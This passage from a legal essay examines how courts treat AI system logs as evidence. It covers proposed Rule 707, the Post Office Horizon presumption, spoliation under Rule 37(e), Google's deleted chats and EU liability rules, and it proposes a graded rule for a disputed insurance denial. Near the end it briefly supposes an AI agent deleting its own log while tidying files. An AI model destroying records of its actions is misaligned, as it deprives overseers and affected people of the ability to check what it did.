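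That hash shows only that nothing changed during copying. If an administrator edited the log in March and an examiner copied it in June, the hashes would still match. The policyholder's lawyer should ask whether anyone outside the company holds a hash from March. Even with a certificate, the policyholder can argue that the log is unreliable.

Someone may also want the jury to believe the AI output that a log records. If the policyholder offers the log to prove that the agent recommended denial, the recommendation doesn't have to be correct. But the insurer might ask an AI model to read the log, then offer as evidence the model's conclusion that the calculator was at fault. An expert who said the same thing would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. It is less clear what applies when an employee just prints out the model's answer. Legal Theory Blog's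 *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to AI output offered without an expert. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought its original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad, and some said there was not yet a problem to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

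In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the draft but didn't recommend adopting it. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under its draft notes, judges would review which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company with poor logs would find it harder to use its own AI's conclusions in court.

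In June the committee's parent body sent proposed Rule 707 back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October to discuss whether the rule was needed. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* lists possible questions. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

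The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, in reserve. Under the draft, a party that claims an item was fabricated with AI would have to produce some evidence, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not genuine. The rule could cover a log entry written with a chatbot. If an administrator changed a time in a database by hand, the false entry would still face only the ordinary, easier test, even though it could mislead a jury just as badly.

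### The Post Office Horizon case

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that it was. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office was among those who wanted this requirement repealed, because prosecutions could fail on technicalities. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the presumption replaced the requirement when Parliament repealed it.

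The Post Office relied on Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, to track money in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. More than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the system, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In a 2019 civil case, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in May 2024.

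Subpostmasters could rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault. That evidence was in Fujitsu's error reports and Horizon's detailed transaction records, which they didn't control. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had prosecuted several people without obtaining those transaction records. A policyholder who had to prove that an insurer's AI log was wrong would face the same difficulty.

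The Ministry of Justice sees the presumption as less important. In a statement reported by BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, the ministry blamed "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and said that changing the presumption would not protect against such failures. It also warned that requiring extra proof could slow cases. Disclosure was central to the scandal, but a prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would have had a reason to look at the records before going to court. The delay would matter more for everyday evidence such as text messages, which a new rule could exempt.

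In January 2025, the UK government opened a consultation titled *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In a government press release, the justice minister Sarah Sackman criticised a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The consultation closed that April. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, news emerged in August of a bug in the courts service's software that had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden from view.

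On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption. Courts would have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the judge was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the minister had sent him a letter comparing other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating it. Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

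Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it after the minister's reply, saying that much would depend on the details of the rules and the guidance to prosecutors. Parallel Parliament also records a complaint that this approach leaves in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". The presumption appears to still be in force as of December 2026.

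## Should a missing log count against the party that should have kept it?

A missing log is evidence against the party that should have kept it only if logs are more likely to disappear when they contain something damaging. US federal courts accordingly allow an adverse inference from lost electronic records only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. Some other rules help the person without the record even when the loss was innocent, because only the other side could have made or kept the record.

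### How much a missing log proves

Suppose policyholders dispute 1,000 denials, and the insurer's AI system was at fault in 300 of them. Logs are missing in 20% of the cases where the system was at fault and in 5% of the others, which makes 60 missing logs in the first group and 35 in the second. So 60 of the 95 missing logs, or 63%, belong to cases where the system was at fault. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, with $F$ for a fault and $M$ for a missing log:

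$$P(F \mid M) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.63$$

The missing log raises the probability of a fault from 0.3 to above 0.5, which is usually enough to win a civil case. If logs went missing equally often whether or not the system was at fault, the probability would stay at 0.3, however many were missing. A missing log can raise the probability from 0.3 to above 0.5 by itself only if logs disappear more than about 2.3 times as often when the system was at fault as when it wasn't.

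The reason a log is missing can change the answer. Suppose accidents destroy 5% of the logs in both groups, and somebody deliberately deletes another 15% of the logs from cases where the system was at fault. The totals are the same as before. Of the 50 logs lost by accident, 15 come from cases where the system was at fault. That is 30%, the same share as among all cases, so an accidental loss is not evidence either way. All 45 of the deliberately deleted logs come from cases where the system was at fault. The 63% figure applies only when the reason for the loss is unknown.

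Real cases are more complicated because people also delete harmless records that embarrass them. Nobody appears to have measured these rates for AI logs.

Even a careless loss can be weak evidence, because a company that mismanages its logs may also mismanage its AI system. Suppose half of the 1,000 denials come from careless insurers, whose systems are at fault in 40% of cases and who lose 15% of their logs. The other half come from careful insurers, whose systems are at fault in 20% of cases and who lose 5% of their logs. The careless insurers lose 75 logs, 30 of them from cases with a fault. The careful ones lose 25, 5 of them from cases with a fault. Of the 100 missing logs, 35 therefore involve a fault, so a missing log raises the probability of a fault only from 30% to 35%.

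### Negligence or intent?

Holding missing evidence against someone is an old idea. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), an English chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury to presume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. The inference was natural because the goldsmith had an obvious motive to withhold them.

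In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, went much further. One company had failed to produce emails in time for trial, and the other wanted the judge to tell the jury that it could draw an adverse inference. The appeals court held that negligence could be enough, because "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone*). This argument concerns who should suffer when evidence is missing, and it applies regardless of what the emails said.

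The committee that rewrote the federal rule in 2015 rejected that approach. In its note to *Rule 37(e)*, it explained that negligence, even gross negligence, "does not logically support" the conclusion that lost information was unfavourable. The information might have helped the party that lost it, so an adverse inference could tip the trial in a way the information never would have. The careless-insurer example suggests the committee overstated this a little, but a rise of five percentage points would rarely decide a case.

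Under Rule 37(e)(2), a judge must find an "intent to deprive" before presuming that lost electronic information was unfavourable, telling a jury that it may or must presume this, dismissing the case or entering a default judgment. Judges were slow to adopt the new standard. An early count in *Amended Rule 37(e)* found that about 100 district court opinions had cited or applied the rule, while more than 60 had ignored it.

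The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) removed any remaining doubt there. Richard Hoffer accused police officers in Yonkers, New York, of using excessive force during an arrest. One officer testified to tasing Hoffer twice, but said the video of the first use "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log showed only one use during the arrest. Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she heard another officer, who was holding a USB drive, say it showed everything the police did and nothing that Hoffer did.

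The trial judge was not convinced that the first video had ever existed, and refused to give the jury an adverse inference instruction. The appeals court agreed, and held that losing evidence negligently or even knowingly is not enough without the intent to deprive the other party of it. Some judges in New York had required "clear and convincing" evidence of that intent, but the court held that it only has to be more likely than not. It reasoned that intent is already hard to prove and usually depends on circumstantial evidence. The judge can decide whether there was intent without leaving it to the jury.

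Policyholders could easily face Hoffer's other problem, proving that the missing record had existed. A policyholder's lawyer should ask for the log and also for the insurer's settings and technical documents, which would show what fields its software normally logged.

A court can still act when it finds carelessness but no intent. In *Perez v. Molina* (2025), another lawsuit over the use of force, a judge in the Southern District of New York found that the defendants had lost video footage because they failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and that the loss had harmed the plaintiff's case. The record did not show that they specifically intended to deprive him of the footage, so the adverse inference was unavailable, but Rule 37(e)(1) allows milder measures to cure the harm.

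These measures can come close to an adverse inference. According to the committee's note, a judge may let both sides present evidence about the loss and tell jurors to consider it with all the other evidence, but may not tell them that they can infer from the loss that the information was unfavourable. Jurors may still infer this if they hear that an insurer let a log expire after a lawyer's letter. Hoffer's lawyer was allowed only to argue for the inference in a closing speech, which carries less authority than a judge's instruction.

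The rule also covers only electronic information. The Second Circuit left *Residential Funding* in place for other evidence, so a court in New York could hold the careless loss of an adjuster's handwritten notes against an insurer, but not the careless loss of an electronic log of the same review. The 2015 *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* gives an extreme example of the penalties for losing physical evidence. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against General Motors about a defective car because the plaintiff had not preserved the car for the company to inspect.

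State courts have their own rules. Two weeks after the federal rule changed, New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* that negligent destruction of evidence can still justify an adverse inference, as Commercial Division Blog's *Adverse Inference Charge Appropriate Even Where Evidence Negligently Destroyed* (2015) reports. New York presumes that deliberately destroyed evidence was relevant, but requires the other side to prove relevance if the destruction was negligent.

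This difference matters for the nursing claim because the policyholder would probably sue in a state court, unless the policy came under the federal law on employers' health plans. A federal court usually hears a contract dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and 30 hours of nursing costs far less.

### Google's deleted chats

Google set many of its employees' internal chats to delete automatically after 24 hours, and left employees under a litigation hold to decide which chats to save. Judges in several antitrust cases criticised this, but differed in how they responded.

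When Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant chats. In the Northern District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023), he told jurors that they had seen evidence that chats were deleted "with the intent to prevent their use in litigation". He said they could, but did not have to, infer that the chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic, but it is not publicly known how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

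Judge Leonie Brinkema tried the Justice Department's advertising technology case against Google in Virginia without a jury. The department asked for sanctions over what it called intentional destruction of evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. Brinkema criticised Google's "systemic disregard" of the evidence rules but imposed no sanction. She added that her decision "should not be understood as condoning Google's failure to preserve chat evidence", as IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025) reports. Judge Amit Mehta had done much the same in the case about Google's search engine.

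The two outcomes can be reconciled. Donato was preparing a jury that had not yet decided anything, while Brinkema had already found Google liable on the evidence that survived. An adverse inference would have added nothing to her findings and could have mattered only for a claim about a third market, which she dismissed. A party that asks for an adverse inference may therefore get it only if its other evidence leaves the result in doubt.

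In May 2025, the plaintiffs in a related New York case relied on all three judges when they asked for permission to seek their own adverse inference. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* describes their evidence of intent, including employees' discussions of which subjects to put in which kind of message. The news organisations suing OpenAI also want a jury instruction, but they have not yet proved what the company intended.

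The lesson for AI logs is that automatic deletion does not protect a company if people chose the setting, or left it on, to avoid a record. An insurer that let its adjusters stop AI sessions from being saved during a lawsuit would be in much the same position as Google.

### Rules that do not depend on intent

When an employer hasn't kept proper records, US wage law relaxes what workers have to prove. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers at a Michigan pottery wanted pay for time they spent walking to their benches and preparing for work, but the employer had no accurate record of it. The US Supreme Court held that a worker must first prove that they did work without proper pay, and can then show how much by "just and reasonable inference". The employer must then produce precise evidence of the amount of work or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it can't, the court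 may award an approximate sum, and an employer that failed to keep legally required records can't object that the sum is imprecise.

Congress later changed which activities count as work, but the rule on proof remained in force. Judge Don Willett (2021) restated the rule in *United States Department of Labor v. Five Star Automatic Fire Protection, L.L.C*, 75 years after the original decision.

Under the rule, the nursing policyholder wouldn't have to show that the insurer had hidden anything, but would have to prove a breach before getting any help, and the missing log would often have been the evidence of that breach. The rule works better for estimating how many people a known fault affected. In 2016 the Supreme Court let workers at a Tyson pork plant estimate their unpaid time from averages based on 744 video observations, because Tyson had kept no records of it. Similarly, policyholders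 who knew that last year's policy had been in the database could use the surviving logs to estimate how many denials it caused.

Florida's rule for missing medical notes helps patients prove the breach itself. Gregoria Valcin had an operation to prevent pregnancy, then nearly died about a year and a half later when an ectopic pregnancy ruptured. The hospital could not produce the notes of the operation, so her expert could not say whether the surgeon had been negligent. In *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin* (1987), Adkins approved a presumption in her favour that the hospital could rebut. According to LexPlug's *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin*, a patient must first show that the hospital's negligence left the records missing or inadequate, and that this hinders the claim. The hospital must then prove that it performed the operation without negligence.

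Florida's Supreme Court rejected a harsher part of the lower court's scheme, which would have violated due process by barring a hospital that deliberately lost the notes from defending itself. *Anesthesiology Care Consultants v. Kretzer*, a Florida appeal ruling from 2001, explains that rebuttable presumptions can shift either the burden of producing evidence or the burden of proof. An insurer that only has to produce evidence can do so with an adjuster's testimony about normal practice. An insurer that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

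A duty to keep records for another purpose can also matter in court. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a male applicant for an art teaching job accused a Connecticut school system of sex discrimination. Officials had destroyed notes and ballots from the hiring process, although a federal regulation required them to keep employment records for two years. The Second Circuit held that breaking a retention rule can justify an adverse inference if the rule exists to protect people like the claimant.

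Rule 37(e) weakens that argument for electronic records, because the committee warns in its note that an independent duty to keep a record does not by itself prove a duty to keep it for the lawsuit. The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* suggests two ways the breach can still count against a company. If the company knew about the retention rule and normally obeyed it, a failure to obey it looks deliberate. And if the rule protects people like the claimant, the company should perhaps have expected a lawsuit from one of them. California's rule that insurers must keep claim files detailed enough to reconstruct events fits the second argument well, because it is meant to let regulators check how insurers treat their policyholders.

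### The European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help than American federal law. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant fails to disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption, but the claimant does not have to prove intent.

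This rule applies most clearly to a log that exists but that the company won't hand over. A company could argue that a log it deleted a year ago, or never made, is no longer "at its disposal". Another part of Article 10 may cover these cases. It presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, and the directive's recitals give the example of a product without legally required logging functions. But the AI Act's logging duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so for at least a year this argument will work mainly for products with their own logging rules, such as cars with automated lane-keeping.

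Article 10 also helps claimants who receive the evidence but still struggle to prove their case. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it. A policyholder whose expert had only a partial log might rely on this.

The nursing policyholder probably couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of care, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. If the policyholder fell at home because no nurse came, the injury could qualify, but a court would still have to accept that a claims agent is an unsafe product if it wrongly denies care.

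EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some usually miss such deadlines. A claimant can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a country is late, the old rules may continue to apply there until its parliament acts. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't create a presumption that contradicts that law.

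In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system ignored a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about it, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the governments and the European Parliament. Some governments and companies had argued that the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act were enough. The withdrawal leaves fault-based claims, including many over financial loss, to 27 sets of national rules.

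An expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 went further. It wanted producers to build in logging wherever a log would typically be essential for finding out what went wrong, as long as the cost and the effect on other people's rights were reasonable. If the log was missing, or the victim couldn't get reasonable access to it, courts would presume the fact the log should have proved unless the defendant rebutted it. Unlike Rule 37(e), the proposal covers logs that never existed.

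### Deterrence, fairness and their costs

When evidence is lost, judges may aim to restore the balance between the parties or to punish the party responsible, a distinction Gross (2015) draws. An adverse inference does both, which is one reason people disagree about it.

The argument for helping the policyholder is that the insurer chose the software, its settings and how long to keep the logs, while the policyholder saw only a letter. Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, two legal scholars, have argued since the 1990s that negligently depriving someone of evidence is a harm in its own right, and that courts should hold the negligent party responsible for it. On that view, a court can make whoever caused the uncertainty bear the resulting loss, without deciding what the log contained.

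Deterrence is another reason. An insurer that faces only mild measures for careless deletion has little incentive to have an engineer spend an afternoon checking that its litigation hold works. But shifting the burden of proof also creates errors. In the first example, 50 logs disappeared by accident, 15 of them from cases where the system was at fault. With no other evidence, all 50 policyholders lose if they have to prove a fault, 15 of them wrongly. If the insurer has to disprove one, all 50 win, 35 of them wrongly. Shifting the burden reduces the number of wrong results only if insurers then lose 21 or fewer of those logs, a cut of at least 58%.

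That calculation probably exaggerates the harm to insurers, because an insurer usually has other records that could clear it and a policyholder usually doesn't. The calculation also counts both kinds of error as equally bad, although one harms a company that lost its own log and the other harms a person who did nothing wrong. Still, it shows why a presumption needs to be rebuttable, and why it is easier to defend when claims like the one in dispute are often justified. If half of such claims are justified, shifting the burden doesn't add errors even if no insurer changes its behaviour.

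Fear of sanctions can also make companies keep too much. The committee that rewrote Rule 37(e) was responding to companies that spent heavily on preservation because courts in different parts of the country might punish negligence severely. With AI logs, much of the harm would fall on the people whose private details are in them. A court can limit this by holding a company responsible only for records a reasonable company would have kept for that kind of decision.

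A stronger objection is that a party can lose logs through no fault of its own. The committee's note lists floods, failed cloud services and malicious software among events that can destroy information despite reasonable precautions. A rule that ignored such events would penalize parties that had been careful, and would give an attacker an easy way to make a company lose its lawsuits.

Small deployers may have little control over what their provider records. A clinic that buys an AI scheduling tool can't redesign the tool's logs, and may not know that they expire after 30 days. The 2019 expert group proposed letting the injured person recover damages from the operator, who could then recover the money from a producer that had failed to build in logging. That protects the victim, but a small clinic might go bankrupt before it recovered anything. A court could instead excuse a deployer that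 had asked for logs in its contract and saved whatever the tool let it export. It should be less forgiving if the deployer stopped paying for storage. The *Judicature* article notes that courts have sanctioned parties whose data disappeared because they did not pay the company storing it.

The drafters of Rule 37(e)(2) had no reason to consider an AI agent that deletes its own log while tidying up files. The rule depends on whether "the party acted with the intent to deprive", and there appears to be no reported ruling on whether an agent's action could count. A court would probably look at the people who instructed the agent or gave it access. An engineer who told it to remove anything awkward would have that intent, while one who gave it too much access would probably only have been careless.

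The most awkward objection is that the law on lost evidence already gives an advantage to companies that never log. A rule that treats careless deletion more harshly than never keeping a log increases that advantage.

### A graded rule for the nursing claim

Under a graded rule, the consequences would depend on why the log is missing and would apply only to facts the log would have shown. The best test of this rule is the policyholder's claim that the insurer promised a proper human review and did not provide one, because that claim depends most on the log.

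| Why the log is missing | What a US federal court can do | What the graded rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| A manager deletes it after the lawyer's letter | Presume that it was unfavourable | The same |
| Nobody tells the engineers to stop deletion | Order measures to cure the harm, without an adverse inference | Make the insurer prove that a proper review took place |
| It expires before anyone expects a lawsuit | Nothing under Rule 37(e) | Nothing, unless another law required the insurer to keep it |
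| The insurer never made one | Nothing under Rule 37(e) | Make the insurer prove the review only if it had a duty to record it |

In a case of deliberate deletion, a lawyer's letter arrives on 20 April, and two days later a claims manager orders an engineer to delete the run. The manager probably wouldn't delete proof of a careful review, so the inference against the insurer is strong. The court could tell the jury to presume that nobody properly reviewed the claim, but it should still let the insurer answer with other evidence, as Florida's court required for hospitals. If a backup survives, the log isn't lost and Rule 37(e)(2) doesn't apply, but the court can use other powers to punish the attempt.

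The insurer sends a litigation hold to the adjuster but carelessly omits its engineers, and the software deletes the log on 31 May. The court can infer very little about the review from this mistake. Under the graded rule, it therefore wouldn't invite the jury to assume that the log was damaging. It would shift the burden of proof to the insurer, which would have to show that the adjuster read the file. Sign-in records, edits to the letter or the adjuster's testimony might be enough.

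It is unclear whether a federal judge could move the burden on one fact under the present rule. The committee's note warns against curative measures that have the same effect as the severe ones, such as barring all evidence on a party's central defence. But the *Judicature* article lists treating particular facts as established among the measures a judge may order, and moving the burden on one fact is milder. The answer may depend on how much else is in dispute. If the missing review is the whole case, moving the burden could decide it, and a judge would have good reason to hesitate. A state court in New York or Florida would have more freedom.

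**Lawful expiry.** The lawyer's letter arrives on 10 June, ten days after the log expired. The software deletes every log after 90 days, whether the review took four seconds or an hour, so the missing log is not evidence of how long this review took. The insurer also didn't break the duty to preserve evidence, because that duty hadn't begun when the log expired. The policyholder should have to prove the claim from whatever evidence remains.

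The exception would follow *Byrnie*. If a law that protects policyholders required the insurer to keep the log for six months, the insurer should have to prove the review, just as if it had carelessly deleted the log after the letter. Without such a law, an insurer could cut its retention period to a week and escape the graded rule almost entirely. A court could address the clearest abuses by examining why the insurer made the change, as judges did with Google's chats. An insurer that shortened the period after a series of complaints about four-second approvals would need to justify the change.

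Suppose the insurer never recorded how long its adjusters spent on any claim. The log is then missing whether the review was good or bad, so the ratio in the Bayesian calculation is exactly 1 and the missing log is not evidence either way about this policyholder's review. Moving the burden of proof to the insurer has to be justified by a duty to make the record, as it was for the pottery's wage records. If the insurer had that duty, the graded rule treats it like an insurer that carelessly deleted its log, but if it had no such duty, it keeps the advantage it gets from recording nothing.

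The graded rule can't remove that advantage by itself. The 2019 expert group would have removed it by creating the duty and the presumption together, but legislators would have to agree on which systems need logs. A narrower change would cover the nursing claim. If an insurer promises in its documents that a person will review each denial, a court could require it to prove that someone did. An insurer could avoid that burden by keeping a short record of each review or by no longer making the promise. Either way, policyholders would have a clearer idea of what they were buying.
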